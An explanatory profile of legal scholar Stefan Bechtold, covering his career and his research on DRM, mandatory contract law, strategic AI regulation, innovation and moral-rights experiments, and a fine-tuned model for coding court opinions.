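# Stefan Bechtold: Career and Research in Intellectual Property, Technology Law and AI Regulation

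## Education, appointments and present roles

Stefan Bechtold (born 1974) is a legal scholar and professor of intellectual property at ETH Zurich. He studied law in Tübingen and at Stanford, worked at a Max Planck institute in Bonn from 2005 to 2008, and has been in Zurich since 2008 or 2009. He writes on copyright, trademarks, privacy, competition law, telecommunications and the regulation of artificial intelligence, often with economists and computer scientists.

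Intellectual property means legal rights over creations and signs, mainly copyright, patents and trademarks. Law and economics is the study of legal rules through the incentives they create and the effects they have. A copyright scholar who takes this approach asks not only whether a particular copy breaks the law, but also whether a longer term of protection leads anyone to write more books and what readers lose as a result. The central privacy law in Europe is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

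The chair's work is broader than its title. The group's October 2024 advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher, the Center for Law & Economics' *Postdoc in Empirical IP/Privacy/Antitrust/AI Governance* (2024), lists empirical and experimental projects on intellectual property, antitrust, privacy, internet law, legal tech, automated decision-making and IT security, along with AI governance. The Center has about 60 researchers and research assistants from law, economics, political science, computer science and data science. ETH has no law faculty, and the chair belongs to its Department of Humanities, Social and Political Sciences.

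### Tübingen, Berkeley and Stanford

Lawyers in Germany train in two stages, each ending in a state examination. Students first study law at university for four or five years and take the First State Examination. They then spend about two years in practical training as *Referendare*, law clerks who rotate through courts, public offices and law firms, before taking the Second State Examination. Those who pass can become judges, prosecutors or attorneys. A doctorate is not part of this training, and many German lawyers never earn one.

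Stanford CIS's *Stefan Bechtold*, a profile from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, lists his first examination in 1999, his doctorate in 2001 and his second examination in 2004. According to Stanford CIS's *Bio*, an earlier biography, he had already started academic work in 1997 as a research assistant to Wernhard Möschel, a competition-law scholar at Tübingen, and held that position until 2004. Over the same years he ran a website called the Link Controversy Page, on the legal questions raised by hyperlinks, frames (one site displayed inside another) and inline images. In 1997 it was still unclear whether linking to someone's page required the owner's permission.

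Bechtold was a visiting scholar at Berkeley's law school in 1999 and 2000. He received his doctorate in law (Dr. iur.) from Tübingen in 2001 with a thesis on digital rights management, technology that controls how people can copy or use a digital work. He then went to Stanford on a Fulbright scholarship and in 2002 received a JSM (Master of the Science of Law), a research degree for people who already have a law degree, usually from another country. That year he also became a non-residential fellow of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

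From 2002 to 2004 he did his clerkship as a Referendar at the regional court of Tübingen. He spent three months of this training, in the summer of 2004, as an intern in a telecommunications law unit of the European Commission. That same year, before he had a professorship or a post outside Tübingen, the German professional association for intellectual property law (GRUR) appointed him to its expert committee on copyright and publishing law.

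### Bonn and the habilitation

In January 2005, Bechtold moved to Bonn to take up a senior research fellowship at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods. The institute had begun in 1997 as a temporary project group and became permanent in 2003. Its researchers studied the law, economics and politics of collective goods, which are goods whose provision and enjoyment a community treats as a common concern. The lawyer Christoph Engel and the political scientist Adrienne Héritier led it at first. Héritier left in 2003, and in Bechtold's time the directors were Engel and the economist Martin Hellwig. The institute dropped its old name at the end of 2025, and the Max Planck Society now lists it as the *Max Planck Institute for Behavioral Economics*.

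Bechtold wrote his habilitation in Bonn, apart from a stay at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law in autumn 2005. A habilitation is a second major thesis, written after the doctorate, that traditionally qualifies scholars for a professorship at German-speaking universities. Möschel continued to supervise him from Tübingen. In the preface to the published version, *Die Grenzen zwingenden Vertragsrechts* ("The limits of mandatory contract law"), Bechtold (2010) says he wrote most of the text between autumn 2006 and summer 2008. The book is about rules that the parties to a contract cannot waive. The Tübingen law faculty accepted the thesis in the summer semester of 2009, after written reports from the professors Möschel, Heinz-Dieter Assmann and Engel.

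Bechtold writes in the preface that close contact with the institute's lawyers, theoretical and experimental economists, and psychologists let him observe how scholars formulate a research question, and that academic training can achieve no more than that. He adds that Hellwig taught him a good deal about economics and something about law.

Bechtold was already publishing with Felix Höffler and Andreas Glöckner, two of the colleagues he thanks in the preface. In 2007 the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods issued a working paper of economic analysis that he wrote with Höffler. A 2009 Max Planck Institute working paper, which he wrote with Glöckner, Janet Kleber and Stephan Tontrup, concerns the endowment effect in groups. The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it.

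### ETH Zurich

Bechtold's Bonn fellowship ended in 2008. He signed the preface in Zurich in June 2009, thanking Gérard Hertig, a law professor at ETH, for the working conditions he had found there. His appointment at ETH therefore dates from 2008 or the first half of 2009. The profiles published by his various hosts do not narrow the date further.

The profiles give no date for his promotion from associate to full professor. An undated Stanford CIS profile lists him as an associate professor in charge of ETH's Master of Advanced Studies in Intellectual Property, a postgraduate programme. The newest profile, the University of Hong Kong's *Stefan Bechtold*, lists him as a full professor.

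Bechtold headed his department at ETH Zurich from 2018 to 2021. ETH departments are roughly equivalent to faculties at other universities, so his role was similar to a dean's, and his colleagues included philosophers, historians and political scientists. While at ETH, he also taught as a visiting professor at New York University School of Law in 2014 and 2022, and at the University of Haifa. HKU also lists research visits to Chicago, Munich and Singapore.

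His second university office is Associate Vice President IP Policy. ProMarket's profile, *Stefan Bechtold*, and the Hong Kong profile both list it without a start date. The ProMarket profile also mentions a research visit to Stanford in 2025. An organisation chart in *OSS at ETH Zurich*, a slide deck by an ETH colleague, Wang (2025), places the office under the Vice President of Technology Transfer and Corporate Relations, whose domain links research with business. The chart shows separate units for licensing, research contracts and entrepreneurship. It therefore seems likely that the IP Policy office looks after the university's rules and leaves individual deals to others. This is an inference from the office's title and the chart, which doesn't describe its tasks.

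An ordinance of the ETH-Rat (2014), the board that governs the federal institutes of technology, requires employees who help create intellectual property to report it to their institution without delay. According to Wang, Swiss law gives the university the economic rights in software that its employees write, which cover use and exploitation. The employees keep the moral rights, such as the right to claim authorship and to prevent distortion of the work.

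Wang's slides name Bechtold in connection with ETH's working group on open-source software, whose licence lets anyone use, study and change the code. The group surveyed researchers and university partners, worked through the legal problems they had met, and helped to revise the open-source part of ETH's intellectual property guidelines. Under the revised policy, ETH counts as the effective owner of the copyright in software that staff write as part of their job. The authors decide whether to release it, but need approval from the head of their research group first. Contributors who are not employees have to assign their copyright to ETH. The authors must also clear any third-party rights in the software, comply with export controls and the licences of any code they have built on, and choose a licence that the Open Source Initiative recognises.

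Wang compares this policy with those of MIT and TU Delft. MIT owns the copyright and approves releases centrally, which lowers the legal risk but adds administrative work. At TU Delft, the authors own the copyright, decide on release and carry out the checks themselves. ETH combines university ownership, as at MIT, with the freedom to release, as at TU Delft. Because the university owns the copyright, others can continue developing a program after its authors have left Zurich. Wang credits the revision to the group, so the policy should not be attributed to Bechtold alone.

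### Advisory roles

Bechtold's most political role outside the university is his seat on the Academic Advisory Board at Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy, which advises the ministry on all questions of economic policy, including many well outside his own subjects. The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Prof. Dr. Stefan Bechtold, J.S.M*, a profile from his years as department head, lists the board under a name the ministry gave up in 2013 ("Economics and Technology"), so his membership may well go back that far.

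According to the same profile, he sits on the board of the Study Center Gerzensee, a foundation set up by the Swiss National Bank, and helps to organise its law and economics courses for doctoral students. He still holds that seat, according to HKU. He is also a fellow of the Society for Empirical Legal Studies, a scholarly society for research that tests claims about law against data. He sits on the steering committee of the ETH AI Center. This appears to be a more senior role than the one in RegHorizon's undated profile, *Prof. Stefan Bechtold*, which lists him as one of the AI Center's affiliated faculty members.

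Bechtold's newest role is at HKU in Hong Kong, which lists him among the people on its law and technology site with a term of service from June 1, 2026 to May 31, 2029. The entry lists his research areas as data privacy and cybersecurity law, AI ethics and governance, and intellectual property and innovation law, but gives no title for the post. It also describes him as a full professor at ETH, so the Hong Kong role is evidently in addition to his Zurich chair.

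Bechtold is no longer head of his department or an adviser to the American Law Institute's copyright project, though older profiles may list both roles. He advised the project from 2019 to 2025. The institute is a private American body of judges, practising lawyers and professors who write systematic accounts of the law for courts to use. It cannot legislate, but judges cite its work.

### Collaborators

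The lawyers he works with include Engel, who runs experiments on legal questions; Jens Frankenreiter, who studies courts and contracts using large datasets; and Filippo Lancieri, who works on competition law and technology regulation. Philippe Aghion, an economist who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, studies growth and innovation. Christian Peukert, also an economist, studies digital markets. Krishna Gummadi is a computer scientist whose research includes testing online platforms from outside.

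Bechtold has also written with people beyond these six. His entry in ETH Zurich's publication database lists 54 items, including a 2019 article with Frankenreiter and the American law professor Daniel Klerman on courts that compete for cases, and a 2017 chapter with Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, on a consortium of medical researchers. He wrote a 2025 piece on the politics of AI regulation with Lancieri and the computer scientist Laura Edelson. He has also continued to write alone, mostly on classic intellectual property topics such as the formats of television shows (2013) and whether Google's sale of advertising keywords violates European trademark law (2011).

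His publication venues have changed along with his colleagues. A profile by the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods from his years as department head lists mainly law reviews and law and economics journals, plus two computer science outlets, *Communications of the ACM* and the networking workshop HotNets. The list at HKU now also includes *Marketing Science*, the machine-learning conference ICLR, and three computer security and privacy venues: IEEE S&P, USENIX and PETS.

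## Legal and strategic argument: copyright technology, contract law and AI regulation

### Digital rights management

Copyright gives authors limited control over their works. In the European Union and the United States, it usually ends 70 years after the author's death. Until then, readers may still quote passages and, in many countries, make copies for private use. In his doctoral thesis on digital rights management (DRM), Bechtold asked what happens to these limits once publishers can set and enforce their own rules. The thesis came out as a German book in Munich in 2002, and an English summary for computer scientists, *From Copyright to Information Law*, appeared the same year.

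Bechtold's concept of DRM covers much more than copy protection. In a review of Bechtold's book *Vom Urheber- zum Informationsrecht*, Meitinger (2003) mentions payment systems, watermarks, digital signatures and licence terms as possible parts of one system. Suppose a publisher doesn't want anyone to print an e-book. Encryption disables the print command. The licence that readers accept when they buy the book also forbids printing, so anyone who gets around the encryption to print it breaks a contract. Laws against circumvention, such as the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, make breaking the encryption itself unlawful. A company that wants to build a reading device needs the decryption technology, whose owner can make the company agree to keep printing disabled.

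The combination matters because the technology alone will fail sooner or later, and law and contract deter the people whom encryption can't stop. Bechtold wrote in the English summary that no commercially viable system would be "technically 100% secure", a line that a student, Yang, praised in slides on *From Copyright to Information Law*.

This arrangement does not oblige the publisher to respect copyright's limits. According to Meitinger, Bechtold gave examples of providers who protected works for longer than the statutory term, or took away users' rights to quote and to make copies for themselves. He concluded that technology and contracts had become the main protection for digital works, with copyright as a backup when they fail. Meitinger compares this to trade secrets, whose owners must guard the information themselves before they can get legal protection. If rights holders can protect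 themselves this way, legislators should worry more about users. Competition might restrain the providers, but if it didn't, Bechtold wrote, "it is the law that has to provide a solution". *DRM and the Law*, a chapter from the American Library Association's publishing arm, quotes that passage and describes a modest legal solution. Since 2006, an exemption from the American circumvention rules has covered e-books when every available edition blocks read-aloud software.

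Kobylarz (2002), in *Life After Copyright*, a newspaper report on a talk in Palo Alto, wrote that Bechtold, then 27, expected copyright law to be obsolete soon. Bechtold told the newspaper that DRM "could potentially supplant copyright law" and that traditional copyright lawyers did not much like the idea. That prediction was wrong, as copyright is still very much in use. The book's more careful view, which keeps copyright as a safety net, has lasted better. According to *DRM and the Law*, buyers of e-books lose the rights to resell the book, keep a personal archive copy and annotate it, which buyers of printed books have.

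Bechtold's follow-up paper, *The Present and Future of Digital Rights Management* (2003), dealt with neglected legal problems and with trusted computing, which builds security checks into a computer's hardware. He never opposed DRM as such, and in the abstract of a February 2003 talk (Stanford CIS, 2003) he called it futile to condemn DRM altogether, because engineers can design it in many ways. He developed the point a year later in *Value-centered design of Digital Rights Management*, an article for the INDICARE Monitor. A DRM system contains a vocabulary of permissions, such as copy, print or lend. If the vocabulary can't express fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without consent, fair use doesn't exist inside the system. Bechtold described Deirdre Mulligan and Aaron Burstein's proposal for a vocabulary that also expresses users' interests, and Dan Burk and Julie Cohen's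 proposal for an outside body that would hold decryption keys and give them to people with a legal right to use the work.

Meitinger's main complaint was that the book offers few solutions of its own. Bechtold also used economic models to look for the right mix of DRM and copyright, and concluded that nobody could determine it objectively.

### When the law should override a contract

DRM licences raise a much older question about which terms the law should stop people from agreeing on. Bechtold's habilitation, a 2010 book on mandatory contract law, approaches this question from the legislator's side. He observes that legislators and courts increasingly restricted freedom of contract during the 20th century in tenancy, employment, consumer and company law, and asks whether there are limits beyond which such rules can't achieve their aims.

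Bechtold gives four reasons why a mandatory rule may be a poor choice. First, it may not work. Lenders must give borrowers a lot of information, but people can absorb only some of it, and many underestimate costs that lie far in the future, which more disclosure does not fix. Second, it may have side effects. Consumers returned goods much less often when sellers voluntarily granted the right to return them than after the law required it, and Bechtold suggests that the legal right may have made buyers less considerate towards sellers. Third, a milder instrument is sometimes enough, such as a default rule that the parties can change or a package of rules that companies can opt into or out of. He develops this argument for the defences that managers use against hostile takeovers. Fourth, people differ, so a rule that protects an inexperienced investor may needlessly restrict an experienced one.

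Bechtold thinks behavioural research can best justify forbidding parties to contract around a rule when the intervention is narrow, targets a specific market and has solid evidence behind it. The field has no general theory of how people decide, and a legislator who tried to follow every finding would end up with unmanageably detailed law. A reviewer in the journal *RabelsZ* praised the range of evidence in 2013 but wanted more concrete proposals, for instance on consumer loans, where Bechtold recommends combining disclosure with control of the contract's terms but leaves the details open. Meitinger had made much the same criticism of the first book.

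### The local game: one government and its companies

Both books largely take the legislator's power for granted. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) drop that assumption in *AI regulation*. Drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, they ask what governments and companies will do when each side pursues its own interests. Most other writing on AI law outlines what good rules would look like. A version of the paper was out in December 2024, before most of the events that now test its argument.

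In a summary for ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold present the argument as two games. The players in the local game are one government and the companies that serve its market.

The government moves first in the game, deciding whether to regulate AI. It may decline because the harm looks small, because enforcement would cost too much, or because of regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated companies instead of the public. If it declines, the game ends with no local regulation, so companies operate freely and citizens bear the risk.

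If the government regulates, each company chooses whether to comply or evade. One way to evade is regulatory arbitrage, which means using differences between countries' rules to escape the stricter ones, for example by moving operations to a more permissive country. If companies comply, the result is local adaptation, which is the best case for the regulator.

When companies evade the rules, the government has to decide whether to enforce them or tolerate the evasion. Enforcement can mean applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A government that lacks the staff or political will tolerates the evasion, so some companies follow the rules and others don't. Consumers then get uneven protection, and law-abiding companies compete against rivals with lower costs.

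The company moves last, choosing whether to stay or withdraw. The paper cites Google's departure from China over censorship and products that American companies have held back from Europe. If a company withdraws, the country's rules remain intact, but its citizens may lose access to the newest technology.

An example with invented numbers, which are not from the article, shows what drives the company's choice. Suppose a market is worth 100 to a company and compliance costs 30, leaving 70. Evasion costs 10, plus a penalty of 60 if the regulator catches the company.

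| Chance of penalty | Value if the company complies | Expected value if it evades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70 | 100 − 10 − 30 = 60 |
| 33⅓% | 70 | 100 − 10 − 20 = 70 |
| 20% | 70 | 100 − 10 − 12 = 78 |

The company complies if the chance of a penalty is 50% and evades if it is 20%, with the switch at one in three. A regulator that can't raise the chance above 20% could raise the penalty instead, but the penalty would have to exceed 100, which is more than the whole market is worth to the company. The example also explains the mixed outcome. A second company that can comply for 15 will do so even at a 20% chance, because evasion would cost it 22 on average, while the first company evades in the same market. Neither has a reason to leave, because a company withdraws only when compliance and evasion would both cost more than the market is worth to it.

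### The global game: four ways to divide the world

The global game adds other countries, which compete for AI companies and investment and sometimes want to export their values. Companies can then play governments off against each other. The ProMarket summary gives two European cases of capture. The authors think Mistral, the French AI company, partly succeeded at capture in the EU, and they say technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator to block enforcement of the GDPR. Capture in Ireland matters elsewhere because many of those companies have their European headquarters there.

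The argument centers on a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A country that tolerates differences between legal systems leaves loopholes open, but if it closes them all by insisting on its own rules for everything its citizens use, it helps to split the world market.

Under "benign fragmentation", many countries have their own regulatory regimes, and all of them tolerate some evasion. This works as long as compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling one product everywhere.

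If the differences become too expensive, governments may harmonize their rules through treaties or mutual recognition, and companies may support such efforts. The authors cite merger control as a precedent. Because a single country can block an international merger, at great cost to everyone involved, competition authorities brought their review procedures closer together. Even this cooperation, they write, is breaking down as governments turn to industrial policy.

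A third possibility, the Brussels effect, works without any agreement. Companies apply strict European Union rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, switched its chargers to USB-C everywhere after the EU required it. It is much less certain that the EU's AI Act will have the same effect, since companies can also keep new models out of Europe. Meta and Apple have already delayed or avoided launches there. Restricting a model's training data to comply with EU rules might also put it at a disadvantage abroad, whereas changing a charger's socket does not.

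The remaining outcome is full fragmentation, in which each country insists on its own regime and companies either build separate products or give up markets. China's controls on training data and foreign AI systems already point in this direction. Fragmentation is the most expensive outcome for everyone, but a government that sees AI as a matter of national security may accept the expense.

### The forecast and what has happened since

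Lancieri and colleagues expect "strategic fragmentation", which lies between these outcomes. They expect countries to insist on independence where it matters most to them, such as in computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where they benefit from it, probably in blocs of allies. They consider a worldwide regime or a Brussels effect unlikely in the short to medium term. They also warn of a bad form of harmonization, in which companies could persuade governments everywhere to adopt the same weak rules.

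Their main evidence was a US executive order and a bill then before Congress, which they read as a major power siding with its own industry. President Trump issued Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, rescinding several of the previous administration's AI safety and transparency measures. The bill would have barred the American states from regulating AI for ten years.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strike the ban from the bill, and the states went ahead with their own laws. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026)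 explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

This is awkward for a model that treats the United States as one player. The federal government and the largest states have been pursuing different policies, and the state laws resemble each other without any treaty. The conflict isn't settled, though, because Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, still described federal preemption, the replacement of state rules by national law, as American policy in January. Preemption harmonizes rules within one country, and if the national rules were weak, it would be a small version of what the authors fear.

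The local game is a better guide to how much these state laws will achieve. New York's law applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. A fine that small will hardly deter anyone by itself. If companies comply, it will be because compliance is cheap, or because they fear bad publicity or stricter laws later. The paper allows for that last motive.

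An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The delay fits the authors' doubts about a Brussels effect, since companies can't spread a standard abroad before they have to meet it at home. It is weaker evidence of capture, because the dates don't show who obtained the delay or why, and the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images.

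On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). The compact, which is still only a proposal, would be a form of harmonization initiated by a government and would increase companies' duties.

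The forecast has largely held up. Fattahi counts more than 70 countries with AI strategies but only about 27 with binding laws specific to AI, and Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) describes diverging EU, American and Chinese rules that raise companies' costs. But the forecast was fairly safe, because "strategic fragmentation" covers many mixtures of rivalry and cooperation. Only a worldwide treaty or general adoption of the AI Act outside Europe would clearly have contradicted it. The warning about harmonization on companies' terms is still unsettled, since the push for preemption supports it but the Senate vote and the state laws count against it.

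A model of this kind can predict the direction of a change. More companies will comply if penalties become more likely, and the Brussels effect will weaken if separate versions of a product become cheaper to maintain. Predicting which of the four worlds will come about, or when, requires knowing how large the costs are. In the example above, the outcome depended on whether the chance of a penalty was above or below one in three, a threshold that came from invented numbers. For AI rules, someone would have to find out what it costs to comply, what it costs to run a separate model for each market, and how often regulators actually impose penalties. Bechtold and other colleagues have done some of this work for privacy law by measuring how websites changed under the GDPR.

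## Controlled tests: innovation experiments and language models that classify court decisions

### Competition and investment in research

Economists have long debated whether competition makes companies innovate more. It gives a company a reason to get ahead of its rivals, but it also cuts the profit from catching up with them. Data from real industries can't easily settle the question, because innovation also affects competition; a successful invention can drive competitors out of the market. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (2018), Aghion, Bechtold and the economists Lea Cassar and Holger Herz avoided this problem by setting the amount of competition themselves in two laboratory experiments.

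The experiments use a step-by-step setting in which companies pay for research and each successful innovation moves a company's technology up one step. At any time, either rivals in a sector are level or one is ahead. The experimenters varied competition by changing the profits of level companies, with lower profits meaning fiercer competition.

Suppose a leader earns 100, a company that has fallen behind earns nothing, and companies that are level earn 40 each. Pulling ahead then adds 60 to a company's profit, and catching up adds 40. If fiercer competition cuts the profits of level companies to 10, pulling ahead adds 90 and catching up adds only 10. Level companies should therefore invest more and laggards less, although a laggard with plenty of time may still hope to catch up and later take the lead.

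The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. More competition significantly increased investment by level companies and reduced it among those that had fallen behind. It also left fewer sectors level, since level companies pull ahead sooner and those behind take longer to catch up. A government that makes a market more competitive may get more research from level companies and less from those behind, and the balance between the two groups will shift over time.

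Laboratory participants know the payoffs, whereas managers have to guess them. The experiments therefore support the theory's account of how people respond to these incentives. Only data from a particular industry, such as the drug industry, can show whether its incentives are similar.

### Building on earlier work or starting afresh

Patent and copyright law both assume that someone who wants to use a protected idea will compare the cost of a licence with the cost and likely value of creating something different enough not to need one. Bechtold, Buccafusco and Sprigman (2016) tested this assumption in four online experiments in *Innovation Heuristics*. They called buying a licence "borrowing" and creating an alternative "innovating".

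In the wagon game, players had 90 seconds to load a wagon with the most valuable selection from twelve goods without exceeding a weight limit. Their score was the value of their load as a percentage of the best possible one. Before starting, they saw another player's solution. They could use as much of it as they liked, but received bonus points if they used no more than two of its items. The bonus represented the licence fee that an innovator saves. The word game worked the same way, except that players made six words from a set of letters, as in Scrabble.

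The researchers recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 50 cents plus three cents a point in the wagon game or one cent in the word game. After excluding people who had misunderstood or broken the rules, they obtained these results:

| Game | Players | What varied | Share who innovated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wagon | 432 | Bonus: 1, 8, 16, 32, 58 or 72 points | 59%, 70%, 71%, 71%, 71%, 66% |
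| Words | 541 | Bonus: 1, 5, 15, 35, 50 or 65 points | 37%, 39%, 39%, 47%, 49%, 60% |
| Wagon | 241 | Earlier solution's score: 60%, 80% or 100% of the maximum | 81%, 69%, 60% |
| Words | 273 | Earlier solution's score: 60%, 80% or 100% of the maximum | 47%, 41%, 86% |

In the first wagon experiment, the size of the bonus for innovating made almost no difference to whether players innovated or borrowed, although a rational player should have switched to innovating at a bonus of somewhere between 10 and 20 points. More than half the players innovated when the bonus was a single point, and a third still borrowed when it was 72 points. With the 72-point bonus, innovators averaged 148 points and borrowers 89, a difference of about $1.76 in a game with a base payment of 50 cents. Part of that difference may reflect skill, because the players chose their own strategy, but skill can hardly explain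 all of it, since the bonus alone was worth $2.16.

Players did respond to the bonus in the word game, even though each point was worth less. The best predictor in both games was how easy players thought it was to innovate. Bechtold and colleagues conclude that players used a mental shortcut, asking themselves whether they could find their own solution but not whether it would be worth more than the one in front of them. The paper acknowledges that players rated the difficulty after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

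The last of the word experiments is the most persuasive evidence for the shortcut. Players in one group saw the perfect list, which contained obscure words such as "zek" and "kype" and was worth 415 points. Nobody could have beaten it by innovating, since the best alternative scored 366 with the bonus. Yet 86% innovated, probably because easy words like "peak" and "key" were still available. The innovators averaged 264 points, and the borrowers averaged 390. In the wagon game, players who borrowed from a perfect solution averaged only 86 points, although copying all of it would have earned them 100.

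It is unclear how far this carries over to a company deciding whether to license a patent. The company has professional advice, months instead of 90 seconds to decide, and far more than two dollars at stake. It also pays a real fee, and people tend to mind losing money more than missing a bonus. But its decision is much more complicated, and it may never find out what the other choice would have brought. Bechtold and colleagues give the example of a scientist who is sure of finding a way around a gene therapy patent and spends more on the attempt than the licence would have cost.

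The paper suggests that the law may need much larger rewards and penalties to change what creators do. That goes further than the results allow, because people responded to money more strongly in one game than in the other. The more modest conclusion, that lawmakers shouldn't assume people will respond rationally, is well supported. Written Description's *More cool lab experiments on creativity* (2016), a post on an intellectual property blog, makes a good case for such work because experiments can separate effects that nobody can measure in the real world.

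The paper also suggests that copyright law could give people who adapt a work without permission rights in what they add, as patent law does. An inventor who improves a patented machine can patent the improvement and then bargain with the owner of the original. Copyright generally gives the original author control over adaptations, so a guitar maker who built an instrument in the shape of Prince's symbol without permission infringed copyright and owned no rights in his own design. The authors do not commit themselves to the reform, which would make licensing more complicated. *The Nature of Sequential Innovation*, a later theoretical article by Buccafusco, Bechtold and Sprigman, adds technology and artistic form, the market, and the creator's own characteristics to the factors that influence the choice.

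### What photographers would accept for their moral rights

In 2006 a Berlin court ordered the railway company Deutsche Bahn to remove a flat ceiling from the city's new main station, because the architect had designed a vaulted one. The change would have cost an estimated €44.5 million. The parties settled and the flat ceiling stayed. The architect had relied on the right of integrity, the moral right to object to distortion of one's work. France and Germany strongly protect this right and the right of attribution, and authors there cannot waive them. American law protects them mainly for visual artists, who can waive them.

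In *The Valuation of Moral Rights*, Bechtold and Engel (2017) tested whether authors care enough about their moral rights to give up money for them. In the summer of 2015, they ran an online photo contest, advertised mostly on Facebook. Entrants did not know it was an experiment. Everyone who submitted a suitable picture received $10 for an exclusive licence to reproduce it. They then decided whether to sell further rights, including the right to use the photo without the photographer's name, to change it, or to destroy it, and at what minimum price, up to $100. The final sample was 202 people from 24 countries.

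To get honest prices, Bechtold and Engel used a reversed second-price auction. They divided the entrants into groups, one for each right on offer, and in each group bought the right from whoever asked for the least, at the second-lowest price. The best strategy for entrants was to ask for the lowest amount they would accept. For example, a photographer who would accept $20 can't raise the payment by asking for $30, because it depends on someone else's price, but would lose the sale if a rival asked for $25. Asking for $5 would risk having to sell for $10.

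Only 30% were willing to sell the right to omit their name, 24% the right to change the photo and 20% the right to destroy it. The average prices were $35, $39 and $43, several times what they had received for the licence. But only 38% would let the buyer pass the ordinary licence on to someone else, which involves no moral right, so much of the reluctance was a general unwillingness to sell anything more. The part specific to moral rights is the difference from that 38%, about 8 percentage points for attribution, 15 for integrity and 18 for destruction. When the buyer could also resell the right to change the photo, the difference shrank to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

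Americans were more willing than the French and Germans to sell the right to change their photos (30% against 13%). They also seemed more willing to give up attribution (39% against 25%), but the evidence for that difference is weaker. In a statistical model that compares each person's prices across the different rights, the Americans who were willing to sell asked for more. But for the right to change a photo, the raw averages were both about $34, and only about eight French and German participants named a price, too few to support a theory about cultural differences between Americans and Europeans.

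Bechtold and Engel argue that if lawmakers care what authors want, the law should give moral rights some protection, and they doubt that Europe and America should treat these rights so differently. They accept that a legislator may have to weigh authors' wishes against those of owners and the public. The experiment is stronger evidence than a survey because it involved real sales and people who believed the contest was real. But most of the entrants were amateurs, and only 14 called themselves professionals. An architect with a billion-euro station, or a novelist who lives on film rights, might answer differently. Kantorowicz, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Nahmias (2025), who used a choice experiment to study the same kind of preferences in *The price of creativity*, point out that research on the subject is still scarce.

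### Lawma: teaching a small model to read court opinions

Scholars who study how judges decide have to extract their data from court opinions. Usually, research assistants read the opinions and record features such as who won and what kind of case it was. They manage perhaps dozens of entries an hour, so most scholars cannot afford to study many thousands of cases. *Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda et al., 2025) tested whether language models could do this work instead. Its nine authors include Bechtold, Engel, Frankenreiter and Gummadi.

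The team built a benchmark called CaselawQA from two databases that legal scholars had already coded by hand, one on the US Supreme Court and the other on the federal courts of appeals. It turned the databases' variables into 260 classification tasks and matched 24,916 cases with the text of their opinions. It then set aside 70% of the cases for training, 10% for checking progress and 20% for the final test. The team split the data by case because one opinion can supply answers to dozens of questions, so a model could otherwise have been tested on an opinion already used in its training.

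In one task, the model has to determine whether the Supreme Court has overruled its own precedent. It receives a definition, the opinion and a yes-or-no question. An opinion counts if it says that an earlier decision is overruled, disapproved or "no longer good law". It doesn't count if the Court merely distinguishes the earlier case, that is, finds the new facts different and leaves the old rule in place. Searching for the word "overrule" would not be enough, since judges also use it when they decline to overrule a precedent. The team compares the model's answer with the one in the database.

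Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, on opinions and questions with the correct answers. Training adjusted the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's output, to make those answers more likely. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy across the benchmark from 59% to 87%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model in the test, reached 78% without fine-tuning. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored 40%.

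Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its closest commercial rival in the test, GPT-4.5, date from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The nine-point gap therefore applies to that generation and is not a reason to prefer a small model today. Fine-tuning improved the same model's result by 28 points, a gain that does not depend on which commercial models were available. Some of that gain probably comes from learning how the coders of these two databases applied their own rules, which even a very capable general model would have to infer from a short definition.

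Fine-tuning also needed fairly little labelled data. On seven of ten selected tasks, hundreds of examples were enough to match or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning transferred less well between courts. A model trained only on appeals court cases averaged 52% on the Supreme Court tasks, compared with 82% for the one trained on cases from both courts. All the opinions came from American appellate courts, so a scholar of Swiss or German courts would need to label some local cases first.

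The fine-tuned model was still less reliable than people. On seven of the nine appeals court variables that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared, its accuracy was lower than the rate at which two human coders agreed. It came close on simple questions such as the general subject of a case, with 93% accuracy against 98% agreement. On whether a decision was liberal or conservative, its accuracy was only 81%, against 94% agreement. This gap is serious because political scientists use the variable to study judges' ideology.

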